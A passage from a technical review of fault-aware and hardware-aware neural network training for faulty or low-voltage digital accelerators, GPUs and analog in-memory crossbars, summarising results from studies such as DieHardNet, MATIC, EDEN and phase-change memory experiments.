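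In their one-bit network, 70 of the 1,920 channels could each lower accuracy by more than 2 points when stuck. Triplicating those 70 added about 50 percent more multiplications, compared with 200 percent for triplicating every channel. Guarding against drops of more than half a point required triplicating 386 channels, which added 173 percent. These increases are large for so few channels because the critical ones are all in convolutional layers, which reuse each filter at many positions in the image. The fully connected layers, which use each weight only once per image, had no critical channels.

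These figures assume that a broken processing element corrupts only one channel. When each element computes two channels, the loss of accuracy depends on which two. Gambardella and colleagues found that with the standard assignment of channels in the first layer, the one-bit network kept at least 74.82 percent accuracy after one element failed. One other pairing would have lowered that minimum to 66.86 percent. Engineers can avoid bad pairings by changing the order in which the accelerator computes the channels, which takes no extra arithmetic.

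Zahid and colleagues combined replication with fault-aware training. In the network with two-bit weights and activations, keeping the worst-case error at 13.84 percent required triplicating 278 channels after ordinary training and 2 after fault-aware training.

That target suits the fault-aware network particularly well. With 5 percent injection and no triplicated channels, its worst-case error was already 13.93 percent, so it needed almost no further protection. A stricter target would require triplicating more channels and would narrow the ratio, although Zahid and colleagues found that the fault-aware networks needed less hardware at every target they plotted. The guarantee covers only one stuck channel at a time, because their tests never combined two.

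### Scattered errors and deeper networks

In the master's thesis *Improved robustness of FPGA dataflow accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Noto (2025) adapted the injection layer to random bit flips in activations, which stuck channels and pixels do not cover. Each activation independently has a probability p of an error. When an error occurs, the software adds a random integer to the activation and wraps the result around to stay within range. All possible values are then equally likely, including the original one, so 1 in 4 errors in a two-bit network changes nothing, compared with 1 in 256 in an eight-bit network.

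High error rates can stop a network from learning, so Noto started from a trained network and raised the injection probability by one percentage point per epoch until it reached the target. The table shows the results for MobileNetV1, a compact image classifier, with four-bit weights and activations on CIFAR10. The columns give the error rate in testing, with errors in every layer.

| Training | No errors | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
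|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.43% | 80.46% | 11.35% | 9.98% | 10.00% |
| 5% injection | 93.75% | 93.64% | 92.68% | 88.88% | 26.86% |
| 10% injection | 92.89% | 92.85% | 92.56% | 92.07% | 74.95% |

With ten classes, 10 percent accuracy is no better than guessing, so the ordinary network failed completely at an error rate of 5 percent, while both fault-aware networks kept most of their accuracy. However, their accuracy fell quickly once the error rate exceeded the one used in training. The network trained at 5 percent lost 62 percentage points of accuracy when the error rate doubled.

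Gradual exposure did not always work. After ordinary training, ResNet56, a 56-layer network with eight-bit numbers, reached 66.45 percent accuracy on CIFAR100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes. Fine-tuned at a 3 percent error rate, it still reached 65.46 percent without errors, but accuracy fell to 10.59 percent at a 5 percent error rate and was close to guessing at 10 percent. A 20-layer version still worked after the same treatment, with some loss of accuracy. Noto attributes the failure to errors growing as they pass through more layers. Eight-bit numbers also allow larger errors than two-bit ones.

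Noto then ran two networks on an FPGA with a circuit that flips bits in activations. Accuracy on the chip stayed within one percentage point of the software simulation throughout. With flips in the most significant bit at a rate of 5 percent, for example, one network scored 60.13 percent in software and 59.91 percent on the chip. The match confirms that the simulation reproduces the chip's arithmetic, but not that real faults resemble the injected ones, because both tests used the same error model.

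### DieHardNet and transient faults on GPUs

FINN's networks store numbers in a few bits, which limits the size of any error. GPUs usually run networks in floating point, where a particle strike can produce an enormous value. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues addressed this problem with DieHardNet, a version of the 44-layer image classifier ResNet44 that combines fault-aware training with three changes to the network's design.

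The first change replaces the usual activation function, ReLU, with ReLU6. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU6 also caps positive values at 6, so a fault that turns an activation into 10,000 does no more harm than one that turns it into 6.

The second change moves that cap ahead of batch normalization, which rescales every channel using its average and spread. In a typical network, batch normalization comes between the convolution (the step that slides filters across the input) and the activation function. During training, it also keeps running estimates of those averages and spreads for later use. A few huge injected errors distort the estimates, and the network then performs worse even on clean images. DieHardNet applies ReLU6 immediately after the convolution, so the errors are small when they reach batch normalization. The third change is the filter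 for NaN values, which a cap does not remove.

Training uses only the block-shaped GPU error patterns. Cavagnero and colleagues, who developed the original recipe, corrupted three quarters of the images in each batch because injecting errors into every image prevented the network from learning. Each channel had a 30 percent chance of damage, and the largest possible multiplier reached 100 by the end of training.

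#### What each change contributes

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested the network at three levels, beginning with errors injected by software into the layers' outputs. They measured the accuracy lost to these errors, in percentage points:

| Version of the network | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 18.20 | 16.38 |
| ReLU6 | 10.60 | 13.55 |
| ReLU6 and fault-aware training | 9.35 | 11.76 |
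| ReLU6 and new layer order | 7.73 | 10.48 |
| All three | 5.92 | 7.46 |

On CIFAR10, the cap alone saved 7.6 points. Adding fault-aware training to the cap saved another 1.25 points, or 1.8 points if the layers were already in the new order. The training saved more on CIFAR100, 3 points with the new order, but the design changes still accounted for most of the improvement. They also made the training more effective, as expected if distorted normalization had been limiting it. On clean CIFAR10 images, the complete network scored 91.31 percent, slightly below the unmodified network's 92.23 percent.

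This test favors fault-aware training because the injected errors came from the same family as those used in training. Even so, the training contributed modestly, and DieHardNet's results are not due to it alone.

#### What the 106-fold gain measures

The second level injects faults into individual machine instructions and lets them spread through the calculation. Its results depend on a distinction between critical errors, which change the network's answer, and tolerable errors, which change some numbers in the output but not the answer. This distinction is common in radiation testing. For example, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses it in its GPU beam experiments.

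On CIFAR10, 10.65 percent of injected faults caused a critical error in the unmodified network, compared with 0.10 percent in DieHardNet, a reported 106-fold gain. These percentages measure the chance that the answer changes once a fault has corrupted the result of a floating-point instruction, not how often a working GPU gives wrong answers.

The number is also imprecise. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues made 2,000 injections per configuration, so the percentages correspond to about 213 critical errors in one network and 2 in the other. Chance alone could have produced seven critical errors instead of two, which would have cut the gain to a factor of about 30. On CIFAR100, the share of injections that caused critical errors fell from 10.53 to 1.80 percent, a gain of less than a factor of six.

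Hardening hardly changed the share of faults that reached the output, which was 46.35 percent for the unmodified network on CIFAR10 and 44.10 percent for DieHardNet. But the errors that reached DieHardNet's output were rarely large enough to change the predicted class.

#### The beam tests

In the neutron beam, the third level, the gain shrank to a factor of between 1.2 and 3.5, depending on the GPU and its error correction. One reason is that a beam strikes a wider range of circuits, and another is that protection itself can add exposure. On the newer of the two GPUs, an Ampere model, the NaN filter increased register use by 16 percent, and with error correction off, DieHardNet had a 35 percent higher rate of tolerable errors than the unmodified network.

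Because beam time was limited, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compared only the unmodified network and the complete DieHardNet, so their beam results don't measure how much fault-aware training contributed on real hardware. In a comparison with other protection methods, they report that DieHardNet covers 93.22 percent of critical errors, but that figure compares DieHardNet's critical errors with its own tolerable ones. Critical errors fell by about 63 percent compared with the unmodified network on the same GPU.

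The beam also caused crashes, which training did little to prevent. Turning on error correction reduced wrong results but raised the crash rate by a factor of 3.13 for the unmodified network and 2.19 for DieHardNet. With error correction on, nearly three quarters of the crashes occurred because the GPU stopped the program when the error-correcting code detected a double error it could not repair.

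### Several upsets in one inference

In strong radiation, several particles may strike a chip while it processes a single input. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues, 2025) studies how accuracy declines as such strikes accumulate, using a small network that reads handwritten digits and MobileNetV2, a larger network that classifies CIFAR10 images.

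Their software imitates an accelerator that stores inputs, weights and outputs as 8-bit integers, and accumulators and biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums) in 32 bits. Before each inference, the software picks a fixed number of bits at random from the entire network and flips each one when the calculation reaches it. The software treats every strike as a single flipped bit, unlike the burst model of Ma and Bloom.

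As the number of flips grew, the accuracy of both ordinarily trained networks fell to chance level. Vinck and colleagues then injected faults into one type of value at a time. The 32-bit values were more sensitive than the 8-bit ones at the same fault rate, because their highest bits normally go unused. If an accumulator holds a sum of 5,000, flipping the bit with place value 2^30 raises it to more than a billion.

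These large errors also interfered with training. The training software keeps adjusting the step size of the 8-bit integers to the range of observed values. Suppose activations normally reach 6, which gives a step of 6/127, or about 0.05. If a few faults inflate the estimated range to 6,000, the step grows to about 47, and every ordinary activation rounds to zero. When Vinck and colleagues injected faults into the 32-bit values, the step size became unstable, so they stopped injecting faults there and assumed that the hardware would protect those values.

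DieHardNet's designers had faced a similar problem when injected errors distorted the batch normalization estimates, and they responded by capping the errors before normalization. Vinck and colleagues do not report trying a cap, so it is unclear whether their networks could have learned to tolerate accumulator faults.

With the 32-bit values protected, fault-aware training did not reduce accuracy when there were no faults. Compared with normally trained versions, the digit network could withstand over 50 percent more flipped bits for a 1 percent drop in accuracy, and MobileNetV2 could withstand three times as many. These networks were tested with the same number of faults as in training. Vinck and colleagues report no results for networks tested at a different fault rate, although radiation levels in space vary.

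Because of the assumption about the 32-bit values, training left out the most harmful faults. In register-level simulations by the same research group, accumulator flips were the most likely to change the predicted class, doing so in up to 30 percent of cases. Handling them still requires extra circuits, whose overhead Vinck and colleagues did not estimate.

They also assumed protection for the control path, the circuits that direct the order of operations, because the circuits handling data take up most of an accelerator's area. A recent study of a different design gives some support for this focus on data circuits. In *Not All Faults Are Equal*, Cai, Kiamarzi and colleagues (2026) injected 100,000 transient faults into a detailed simulation of a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once. Among the faults that had any visible effect, at least 86 percent of those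 in logic circuits and 91 percent of those in storage elements corrupted data. The rest disrupted control signals, which can deadlock the processor. Training cannot help with a deadlock, because the processor returns no answer.

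## Training for the known faults of one chip

Engineers who can test the actual chip can record which memory cells or arithmetic units fail, apply exactly those errors at every training step, and install the finished network on that chip alone. Training is easier than with randomly placed errors because the faults stay in the same places. But every chip needs its own tests and training run, and the network may fail if the errors change.

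### Weak memory cells on a measured chip

*MATIC* (Kim, Howe et al., 2017) used this approach to run a small accelerator's weight memory below its safe voltage. Slight mismatches between the transistors in an SRAM cell give it a preferred value, 0 or 1. At a low enough voltage, reading a cell that holds the other value flips it to the preferred one, and it stays there. The failing cells lie in random places, but each one keeps returning the same value, which the method relies on.

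Before training, a computer tests the memory at the intended voltage and records the position of each failing cell and the value it returns. The training software turns this list into two bit masks for each weight, an OR mask that forces some bits to 1 and an AND mask that forces others to 0. Suppose the memory should hold the integer 64, or 01000000, but the bit with place value 8 always reads 1 and the bit with place value 64 always reads 0. The OR mask 00001000 gives 01001000, and the AND mask 10111111 then gives 00001000, so the network computes with 8 instead of 64.

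Every forward pass uses the masked weights, and the update rule is

new weight = m − α × (gradient of the loss with respect to m) + ε

where m is the masked weight, α is the step size of gradient descent, and ε is the fraction that rounding removed. The last term matters because most updates are smaller than the gap between neighboring integers. With the gap of 0.000787 from the earlier example, an update of 0.0001 would disappear in rounding every time. If the software keeps the fraction, about eight such updates move the stored integer by one.

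Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 65-nanometer chip of their own design, with eight processing elements and 9 kilobytes of weight memory. Its rated voltage was 0.9 volts. Bit errors began at 0.53 volts, and at 0.50 volts 28 percent of the cells failed. The table shows the share of test examples the chip misclassified with and without the adapted training.

| Task | 0.9 V | 0.50 V, ordinary | 0.50 V, adapted | 0.46 V, ordinary | 0.46 V, adapted |
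|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9.4% | 70.7% | 13.0% | 84.0% | 15.6% |
| Face detection | 12.5% | 33.6% | 15.6% | 47.7% | 15.8% |

The networks were very small, with about 3,500 weights in the one for digits. Kim and colleagues chose compact designs so that spare capacity would not hide the errors.

Kim and colleagues report a 3.3-fold energy saving, from 67.08 picojoules per clock cycle at 0.9 volts to 20.60 with the memory and logic sharing a 0.55-volt supply. At room temperature, this saving came from removing the safety margin and not from tolerating errors, because the first errors appeared only at 0.53 volts. Lowering the memory to 0.50 volts, where the adapted training is essential, reduced the total by only another 3 percent, to 19.98 picojoules. The clock also ran at 17.8 megahertz in these low-voltage modes, compared with 250 at 0.9 volts. Kim and colleagues expect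 larger savings in bigger memories and newer processes, where the weakest cells fail sooner as the voltage drops. They cite a 45-nanometer memory in which failures began at about 0.66 volts.

The masks are valid only while the same cells fail, and which cells fail depends on temperature as well as voltage. MATIC therefore uses eight of the weakest cells in each weight memory as warning sensors called canaries. Between inferences, a controller lowers the voltage step by step until a canary fails, then raises it one step and restores the canaries' contents. In a test chamber that ranged from −15 to 90 °C, the controller raised the voltage when the chip was cold and lowered it when the chip was warm.

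### Fitting a network to a DRAM module

*EDEN* (Koppula, Orosa and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to off-chip DRAM. It lowered two settings below the manufacturer's limits: the supply voltage, normally 1.35 volts, and the wait between opening a row of memory and reading it, normally 12.5 nanoseconds.

EDEN does not train on a list of every bad cell. It fits a statistical error model to the memory module, choosing among four candidates:

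- errors spread evenly over the memory
- errors concentrated in certain columns
- errors concentrated in certain rows
- errors that depend on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1

Each model specifies what share of the cells are weak and how often a weak cell produces an error. The software picks the model that makes the measured errors most probable. Testing a 4-gigabyte module took under four minutes.

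The network then retrains with errors from this model in the forward pass only. As in Noto's experiments, the error rate starts at zero and rises every two epochs. After 10 to 15 epochs, networks tolerated 5 to 10 times as many errors as before. For ResNet101, a 101-layer image classifier, retraining on CIFAR10 took ten minutes. After retraining with an error model that fitted the module, ResNet101 kept 89 percent accuracy at an error rate more than ten times higher than before, while a poorly fitting error model brought little improvement.

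Besides retraining, EDEN uses a small circuit in the memory controller that zeroes any value outside the range seen in ordinary training. In eight networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, this filter raised the tolerable error rate from about 1 in 10 million bits to 1 in 1,000, a much larger gain than retraining gave.

With both protections, the networks differed widely in the errors they could tolerate for a loss of less than 1 percent in accuracy. These are the limits for 8-bit versions on one module:

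| Network | Tolerable bit error rate | Voltage reduction | Shorter wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.0% | 0.35 V | 6.0 ns |
| ResNet101 | 4.0% | 0.30 V | 5.5 ns |
| DenseNet201 | 1.5% | 0.25 V | 2.0 ns |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5% | 0.10 V | 1.0 ns |

Error tolerance also varies within a single network. Some of ResNet101's weights tolerated an error rate of 13 percent, while activations and the first layers usually tolerated less. EDEN can measure the tolerance of each layer's weights and activations, then place the sensitive data in memory regions with few errors and the rest in regions with a lower voltage or a shorter wait. Running different regions at different voltages requires changes to the memory chips.

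In simulations, EDEN reduced DRAM energy by 21 percent on a conventional processor, 37 percent on a GPU, and 31 and 32 percent on two accelerators. The simulations used one setting for the whole memory, so they do not measure what careful placement would add. The shorter wait for memory sped up the conventional processor by 8 percent on average and the GPU by 2.7 percent. It did not speed up the accelerators, which read memory in a predictable order and so can fetch data in advance.

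DRAM accounts for only part of a system's energy use. For one accelerator with low-power DRAM, Koppula and colleagues estimate a total energy saving of 26.8 percent in fully connected layers but only 7 percent in convolutional layers. They tested only one small network, LeNet, on real DRAM modules. It kept its accuracy when the voltage was lowered by about 0.25 volts or the wait time was shortened by 4.5 nanoseconds.

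### Pruning around broken multipliers

Permanent faults in the arithmetic circuits do not depend on a voltage setting, so they are better suited to training from a fault map. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) simulated an accelerator modeled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit, with a 256-by-256 grid of units that each multiply and add. Four faulty units out of 65,536 reduced the accuracy of a speech-recognition network from 74.13 to 39.69 percent. The faults often affected the high-order bits, so a few units added large errors to the sums.

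One broken unit damages many weights because a layer's weight matrix is usually larger than the grid. The software cuts the matrix into tiles of 256 by 256 weights and loads them one after another. The weight that connects input j to output i goes to row j mod 256 and column i mod 256, where "mod" is the remainder after division. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs needs 64 tiles, so one unit can handle up to 64 of the layer's weights.

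In convolutional layers, rows correspond to input channels and columns to output channels. A unit therefore handles all nine weights that a 3 by 3 filter applies to one input channel. The third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, has 256 input and 384 output channels. Each unit in the first 128 columns handles two sets of nine weights from that layer, plus weights from other layers.

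The remedy is to remove the weights assigned to faulty units. After factory tests locate these units, a bypass circuit in each one lets the running sum skip it, which has the same effect as a weight of zero. Loading a zero into a faulty unit would not be enough, since its adder could still corrupt the sum. The bypass adds about 9 percent to the chip's area. The software sets the affected weights to zero and retrains the others, resetting the removed weights to zero after every update.

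Pruning alone kept the digit and speech networks close to their original accuracy when up to 25 percent of the units were faulty. At 50 percent, they also needed retraining. AlexNet lost much more accuracy from pruning alone, and at a fault rate of 50 percent it lost 8 percent even after retraining.

Older designs avoided a faulty unit by switching off its entire row or column, which slows the chip. If 256 units, or 0.4 percent of the grid, failed at random positions, about 63 percent of the columns would contain at least one. Pruning does not slow the chip, although Zhang and colleagues assumed that the memory and control circuits worked correctly.

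A chip can also keep using its faulty unit. In *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024), Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues studied chips that use floating-point numbers and have one stuck bit in a weight register or in a link between units. They fine-tuned the network with the stuck bit included in the calculation, but only for faults in the higher mantissa bits, where errors are moderate. For many faults in the exponent or sign, they instead rescaled, shifted or rearranged the numbers so that the stuck bit already had the right value. These methods need no new circuits and increased running time by 17.8 percent on average. They handle only some kinds of single fault.

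### Reducing the cost per chip

Retraining AlexNet for 25 epochs took Zhang and colleagues about an hour per chip. With 25 percent of the units faulty, five epochs worked nearly as well and took 12 minutes. Total retraining time grows in proportion to the number of chips and depends heavily on the network. In *eFAT*, Hanif and Shafique (2023) measured 13.9 seconds per epoch for a small classifier on CIFAR10 and about 150 minutes for a larger one on ImageNet, using one GPU. At one epoch per chip, retraining for a thousand chips would take under four hours with the small classifier and 104 days with the larger one.

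Retraining takes less time if each chip gets only as many epochs as it needs. In *Reduce* (2023), Hanif and Shafique first retrain a network on simulated fault maps with different fault rates and record how many epochs it needs to reach a target accuracy. Each chip then gets the number of epochs recorded for its fault rate. Maps with the same fault rate needed different numbers of epochs, and using the average left some chips undertrained, so Hanif and Shafique used the highest number from five trials. For 100 simulated faulty chips, this met a 91 percent accuracy target more reliably and with less training than giving every chip the same number of epochs.

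Another option is to train one network for several chips, removing every weight that at least one of them cannot use. The *eFAT* framework includes a test for when this saves training time. If two chips each have 10 percent of their units faulty, in unrelated positions, 19 percent of the positions are faulty in at least one chip. The number of epochs needed rises roughly exponentially with the fault rate, so one run at 19 percent will usually take longer than two runs at 10 percent. Merging the two fault maps helps only when they overlap much more than they would by chance.

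Xu and colleagues moved part of the training onto the faulty device. In their framework, R2F, the device runs the forward pass with its own errors and sends each layer's output to a server. The server calculates the gradients and returns updated weights. The volume of data makes this difficult. For a batch of 16 images, MobileNet's layer outputs take up 30 times as much space as its weights.

To shrink the transfer, the device approximates the correct output by triple modular redundancy, running each layer three times. It then sends only the differences between the faulty and corrected outputs, which are mostly zeros and compress well. The server recalculates the correct outputs from the input images and adds the differences to recover the faulty outputs. The method shortened retraining by 88 percent at a bit error rate of 1 in a million and by 38 percent at 1 in 10,000.

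R2F's experiments simulated an accelerator with random soft errors, which have no fixed pattern for the network to learn. A server that knows the error rate can generate such errors itself. Xu and colleagues found that training on the server worked well when its error rate was close to the real one, but helped little when it was 50 times too high or too low. Sending data between the accelerator and the server would be easier to justify for a permanent fault, because the forward pass would include the fault's effects even if nobody had located it. Xu and colleagues did not test permanent faults.

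Faults that appear after a chip leaves the factory require new tests as well as new training. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes a circuit that adds 3 percent to the array's area and checks the array whenever it loads a new tile of weights. *FLARE* (2026) uses specially constructed inputs to identify the faulty unit in a single test. With 16-bit integers, its failure rate was negligible for arrays of up to 256 by 256 units. Work on resistive memory has begun to produce repair methods that do not need a fault map, such as the one proposed in *STAR* (2026).

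### When the pattern changes

Stutz and colleagues tested how networks trained for one set of faults perform under another. They trained CIFAR10 classifiers with the same 2.5 percent of weight bits flipped at every step, then tested them with that pattern, with the errors that would remain at a higher voltage (1 percent of bits), and with new random patterns. The table gives the robust test error (the share of images misclassified with the errors present).

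| Training | Same pattern, 2.5% | Same pattern, 1% | Random patterns, 1% | Random patterns, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 7.87% | 14.14% | not reported | not reported |
| Fixed pattern and weight clipping | 7.41% | 8.50% | 12.09% | 61.59% |

The clipped network was useless on another chip's errors at the error rate it had trained for. The result at 1 percent is more surprising, because all of those errors had been present in training. The network had probably come to depend on the wrong values. About 660,000 of its 44 million stored bits had been wrong throughout training and were now right, which changed the weights it had learned to use. Weight clipping reduced this problem but did not remove it.

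Stutz and colleagues report the same failures for patterns measured on real chips. Their simulated errors invert whatever bit the memory holds, while MATIC's cells settle on a preferred value. If engineers store the masked weights, every failing cell already holds its preferred value and should return it at higher voltages too, though neither group tested this. Storing the masked weights would not help when cold or aging causes more cells to fail, which MATIC's canaries are meant to prevent.

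Knowing the pattern also brought little benefit at these error rates. Stutz and colleagues trained another network on new random errors at every step, which required no measurements of the chip. On a real chip with 2.75 percent of its bits wrong, this network had a robust error of 7.58 percent, almost the same as the 7.41 percent of the clipped network on the pattern it was trained on. The comparison slightly favors random errors, because the network trained on them also used an improved form of clipping with a separate limit for each layer.

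### When one network per chip is worth the cost

These results favor training one network for all chips when memory errors are scattered and affect no more than a few percent of cells. Training for a known pattern makes more sense at much higher fault rates, such as the 28 percent of failing cells on the MATIC chip or the 25 to 50 percent of broken multipliers that Zhang and colleagues considered. It also suits faults that stay the same. A bypassed multiplier contributes zero at every voltage and temperature, so a map of broken multipliers stays valid until another one breaks. A map of weak memory cells is less dependable, since most of the errors on the chips that Stutz and colleagues profiled were not persistent.

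When the goal is to save energy, retraining also has to save more than it uses. A 250-watt GPU running for ten minutes uses 150 kilojoules. A device that saves 1 watt by running at low voltage recovers that energy in about 42 hours of operation, but one that saves 10 milliwatts needs 174 days. Every update to the network requires retraining again, which for 10,000 devices would take 69 days of GPU time. Retraining is much easier to justify when it rescues a chip that the manufacturer would otherwise throw away, since 12 minutes of computing costs little compared with a new accelerator.

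Even then, the owner must be able to retrain the network. A manufacturer that sells repaired chips for general use does not know which networks its customers will run, and each customer would have to adapt every network to its own chip.

A fault map can be useful without retraining. In *Ensuring the Accuracy of CNN Accelerators Supplied at Ultra-Low Voltage*, Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero use factory tests to mark each 16-bit location in the activation memory as sound or faulty. If only the upper half of a location has faults, the circuit stores the bits in reverse order, so the faults fall on less important bits. It also shifts the bits of faulty locations two places, which works because the top bits of an activation are nearly always zero. If both halves of a location have faults, its activation goes to a part of the memory that stays at a safe voltage.

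In simulations of four image classifiers, accuracy did not fall when 6.9 percent of the activations had faults. The activation memory used 8.2 percent less energy than at its lowest safe voltage but took up 15.4 percent more area. The marks are the same for every network, so a customer can install a new network without retraining it for the chip.

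## Training for analog and resistive-memory devices

A digital chip stores each weight as bits, so a hardware fault corrupts some weights and leaves the others exact. In analog in-memory computing, each weight is stored as a physical property of a memory cell, and nearly every weight is slightly wrong all the time. Engineers therefore usually add similar errors during training, a method called hardware-aware training.

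### Multiplying with currents

The memory cells sit in a grid called a crossbar. Each cell has a conductance G, a measure of how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, a voltage V across the cell produces a current I = G × V, so the cell multiplies the input voltage by its conductance. The currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire.

Suppose a column has two cells with conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts. Each cell multiplies its conductance by its input voltage, so the cells pass 1 and 4 microamperes, and the column wire carries their sum, 5 microamperes. A crossbar of 512 by 512 cells does 262,144 multiplications at once without moving any weights. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency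 of an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor for networks that fit on the chip.

Conductance cannot be negative, so designers often use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2020) sets the target conductance for a weight W at W × G_max/W_max, where G_max is the highest conductance that engineers can program reliably and W_max is the largest weight in the layer. With G_max at 25 microsiemens and W_max at 0.1, a weight of 0.0504 becomes 12.6 microsiemens in the positive cell and nearly zero in the negative one. For a negative weight, the negative cell holds the larger conductance.

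Converters at the edges of the crossbar turn activations into voltages and turn the resulting currents back into numbers. Digital circuits do the remaining work, such as applying activation functions.

Several kinds of memory can hold the weights. Phase-change memory uses a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous (glass-like). An electrical pulse sets the conductance by changing the size of the amorphous region. Resistive memory (ReRAM) typically changes the resistance of a metal oxide. Researchers have also used flash and magnetic memory.

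### Sources of error

Programming a cell sets its conductance only approximately. Joshi and colleagues programmed 10,000 phase-change cells to each of 11 conductances and measured the spread. The median standard deviation was 0.94 microsiemens, or 3.8 percent of the maximum conductance, G_max. Repeated readings of the same cell also fluctuate, an effect called read noise.

Phase-change cells then lose conductance over time, an effect known as drift:

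G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Here t₀ is the time of the first reading and ν is the drift exponent, which averaged 0.06 in these cells. A cell first read 25 seconds after programming would keep about 61 percent of its conductance after a day and 43 percent after a year. The exponent varies from cell to cell, so the weights also change relative to one another.

A few cells do not respond to programming and remain stuck at one conductance. The circuits around the cells also add errors. Wire resistance lowers the voltage that reaches some cells. Precise analog-to-digital converters use a lot of space and energy, so designers choose coarse ones, which round the column currents and clip any that exceed their range.

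Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, simulated most of these effects together, using measurements of phase-change cells. The simulated crossbar's output was off by about 15 percent, roughly the error from rounding weights or inputs to 4 bits. *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age* reports a similar effective precision, between 3 and 4 bits, measured on all 64 cores of a real phase-change chip.

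### Training with noisy weights

Joshi and colleagues combine programming and read noise into one random term:

noisy weight = W + η × W_max × τ

where τ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, drawn separately for each weight. The noise level η is the measured standard deviation of the conductance divided by G_max, here 3.8 percent. If W_max is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0038, about five steps of the 8-bit integers in the earlier example.

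Training starts from a network that already works and repeats four steps:

1. Add new noise to every weight and run the examples through the network.
2. Calculate the gradients using the clean weights.
3. Update the clean weights and discard the noise.
4. Clip outlying weights and recalculate W_max, so that the noise keeps the same relative size.

If the noise stayed in the weights after each step, it would accumulate and gradually erase what the network had learned. The largest weight, W_max, sets the noise for the entire layer, so clipping large weights reduces the noise. If one weight is ten times as large as the layer's standard deviation, noise of 3.8 percent of W_max equals 38 percent of that standard deviation. Joshi and colleagues clipped the weights of their CIFAR10 network at two standard deviations, which reduces the noise to about 8 percent of the standard deviation.

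Researchers disagree about whether to use the noisy weights for computing the gradients as well as the output. Rasch and colleagues do, because those weights produced the output, and they call this more mathematically correct. Joshi and colleagues tried it and saw no improvement. Both methods update the clean weights.

#### A test with real cells

Joshi and colleagues used noise in training ResNet32, an image classifier with 361,722 weights, then programmed each weight into two cells of a phase-change chip. With the weights read back from the chip 25 seconds after programming, the network scored 93.75 percent on CIFAR10, compared with 93.87 percent in software with ordinary training.

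The chip only stored the weights in this experiment. Software read the conductances and did the multiplications, so the test included the errors of real cells but not those of converters or wires.

In simulations, a network generally did best when the noise in training was about as strong as the noise in testing. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the original with noise of up to 5 percent. Once the training noise exceeded 8 percent, the network could no longer reach its original accuracy even without noise in testing. After tuning, adding noise to the activations or even the input images gave similar accuracy on CIFAR10 to adding it to the weights, although weight noise preserved accuracy better as the cells drifted.

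ImageNet was harder. In simulation, ResNet34 reached 71.6 percent accuracy with noise training, about 6 points higher than with ordinary or 4-bit training. Joshi and colleagues found that retraining left the weights close to their original values and mainly adjusted batch normalization. Rekhi and colleagues had come to a similar conclusion in 2019 after retraining ResNet50 with simulated analog error.

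#### Compensating for drift

Training did not protect ResNet32 from conductance drift. Without compensation, its accuracy fell to chance level within about 1,000 seconds. The average conductance had dropped by only a fifth by then, but the effect compounds because activations shrink at every layer.

Most of this loss is easy to reverse. The chip measures the total current from some of its columns just after programming and again later, at the same voltage. If the current has fallen to 61 percent of its first value, digital circuits multiply the crossbar's outputs by 1.64. With this correction, ResNet32's accuracy stayed above 92.6 percent for a day.

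A single correction factor cannot correct cells that drift at different rates. After a day, a cell with a drift exponent of 0.05 would be about 8 percent too high after the correction, and one with an exponent of 0.07 about 8 percent too low. Joshi and colleagues also recalculated the batch normalization averages from 2,600 training images, which kept accuracy above 93.5 percent for the day. The recalculation takes extra computation and requires images like the ones the network will see.

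### Eleven networks in simulation

Rasch and colleagues extended the method to 11 networks with between 0.3 and 108 million parameters. Their training software simulated 8-bit converters, limited ranges, wire resistance, read noise and programming errors. They added drift only during testing, with a correction like the one above.

The table shows test error for four of the networks. The ordinary networks received new digital scaling factors but kept their weights.

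| Network and task | No analog errors | Ordinary, after 1 hour | Hardware-aware, after 1 hour | Hardware-aware, after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 23.87% | 32.51% | 24.82% | 27.16% |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | 25.57% | 47.38% | 28.22% | 36.09% |
| LSTM, speech recognition | 14.05% | 16.11% | 14.29% | 14.52% |
| RNN-T, speech recognition | 11.80% | 28.16% | 12.36% | 13.28% |

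Hardware-aware training helped all 11 networks. After an hour, five of them had lost less than 1 percent of the gap between their original accuracy and random guessing. The recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, lost the least accuracy. The deep image classifiers lost the most, and DenseNet121 lost more than 10 points in a year.

Rasch and colleagues also increased one type of error at a time until the average error of a crossbar's output rose from 15 to 20 percent. Errors in the inputs and outputs, such as converter rounding and noise in the output circuits, reduced accuracy much more than errors in the weights. One difference is that output noise, unlike a weight error, does not shrink with the input, so it can mask a small result. Training with noisy weights alone therefore omits the errors that reduce accuracy most.

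Joshi and colleagues reported that 8-bit converters reduced accuracy by less than 0.15 points, but they fitted each converter's range to the activations of its layer. Converter ranges on real chips are often less adjustable.

### Transformers and language models

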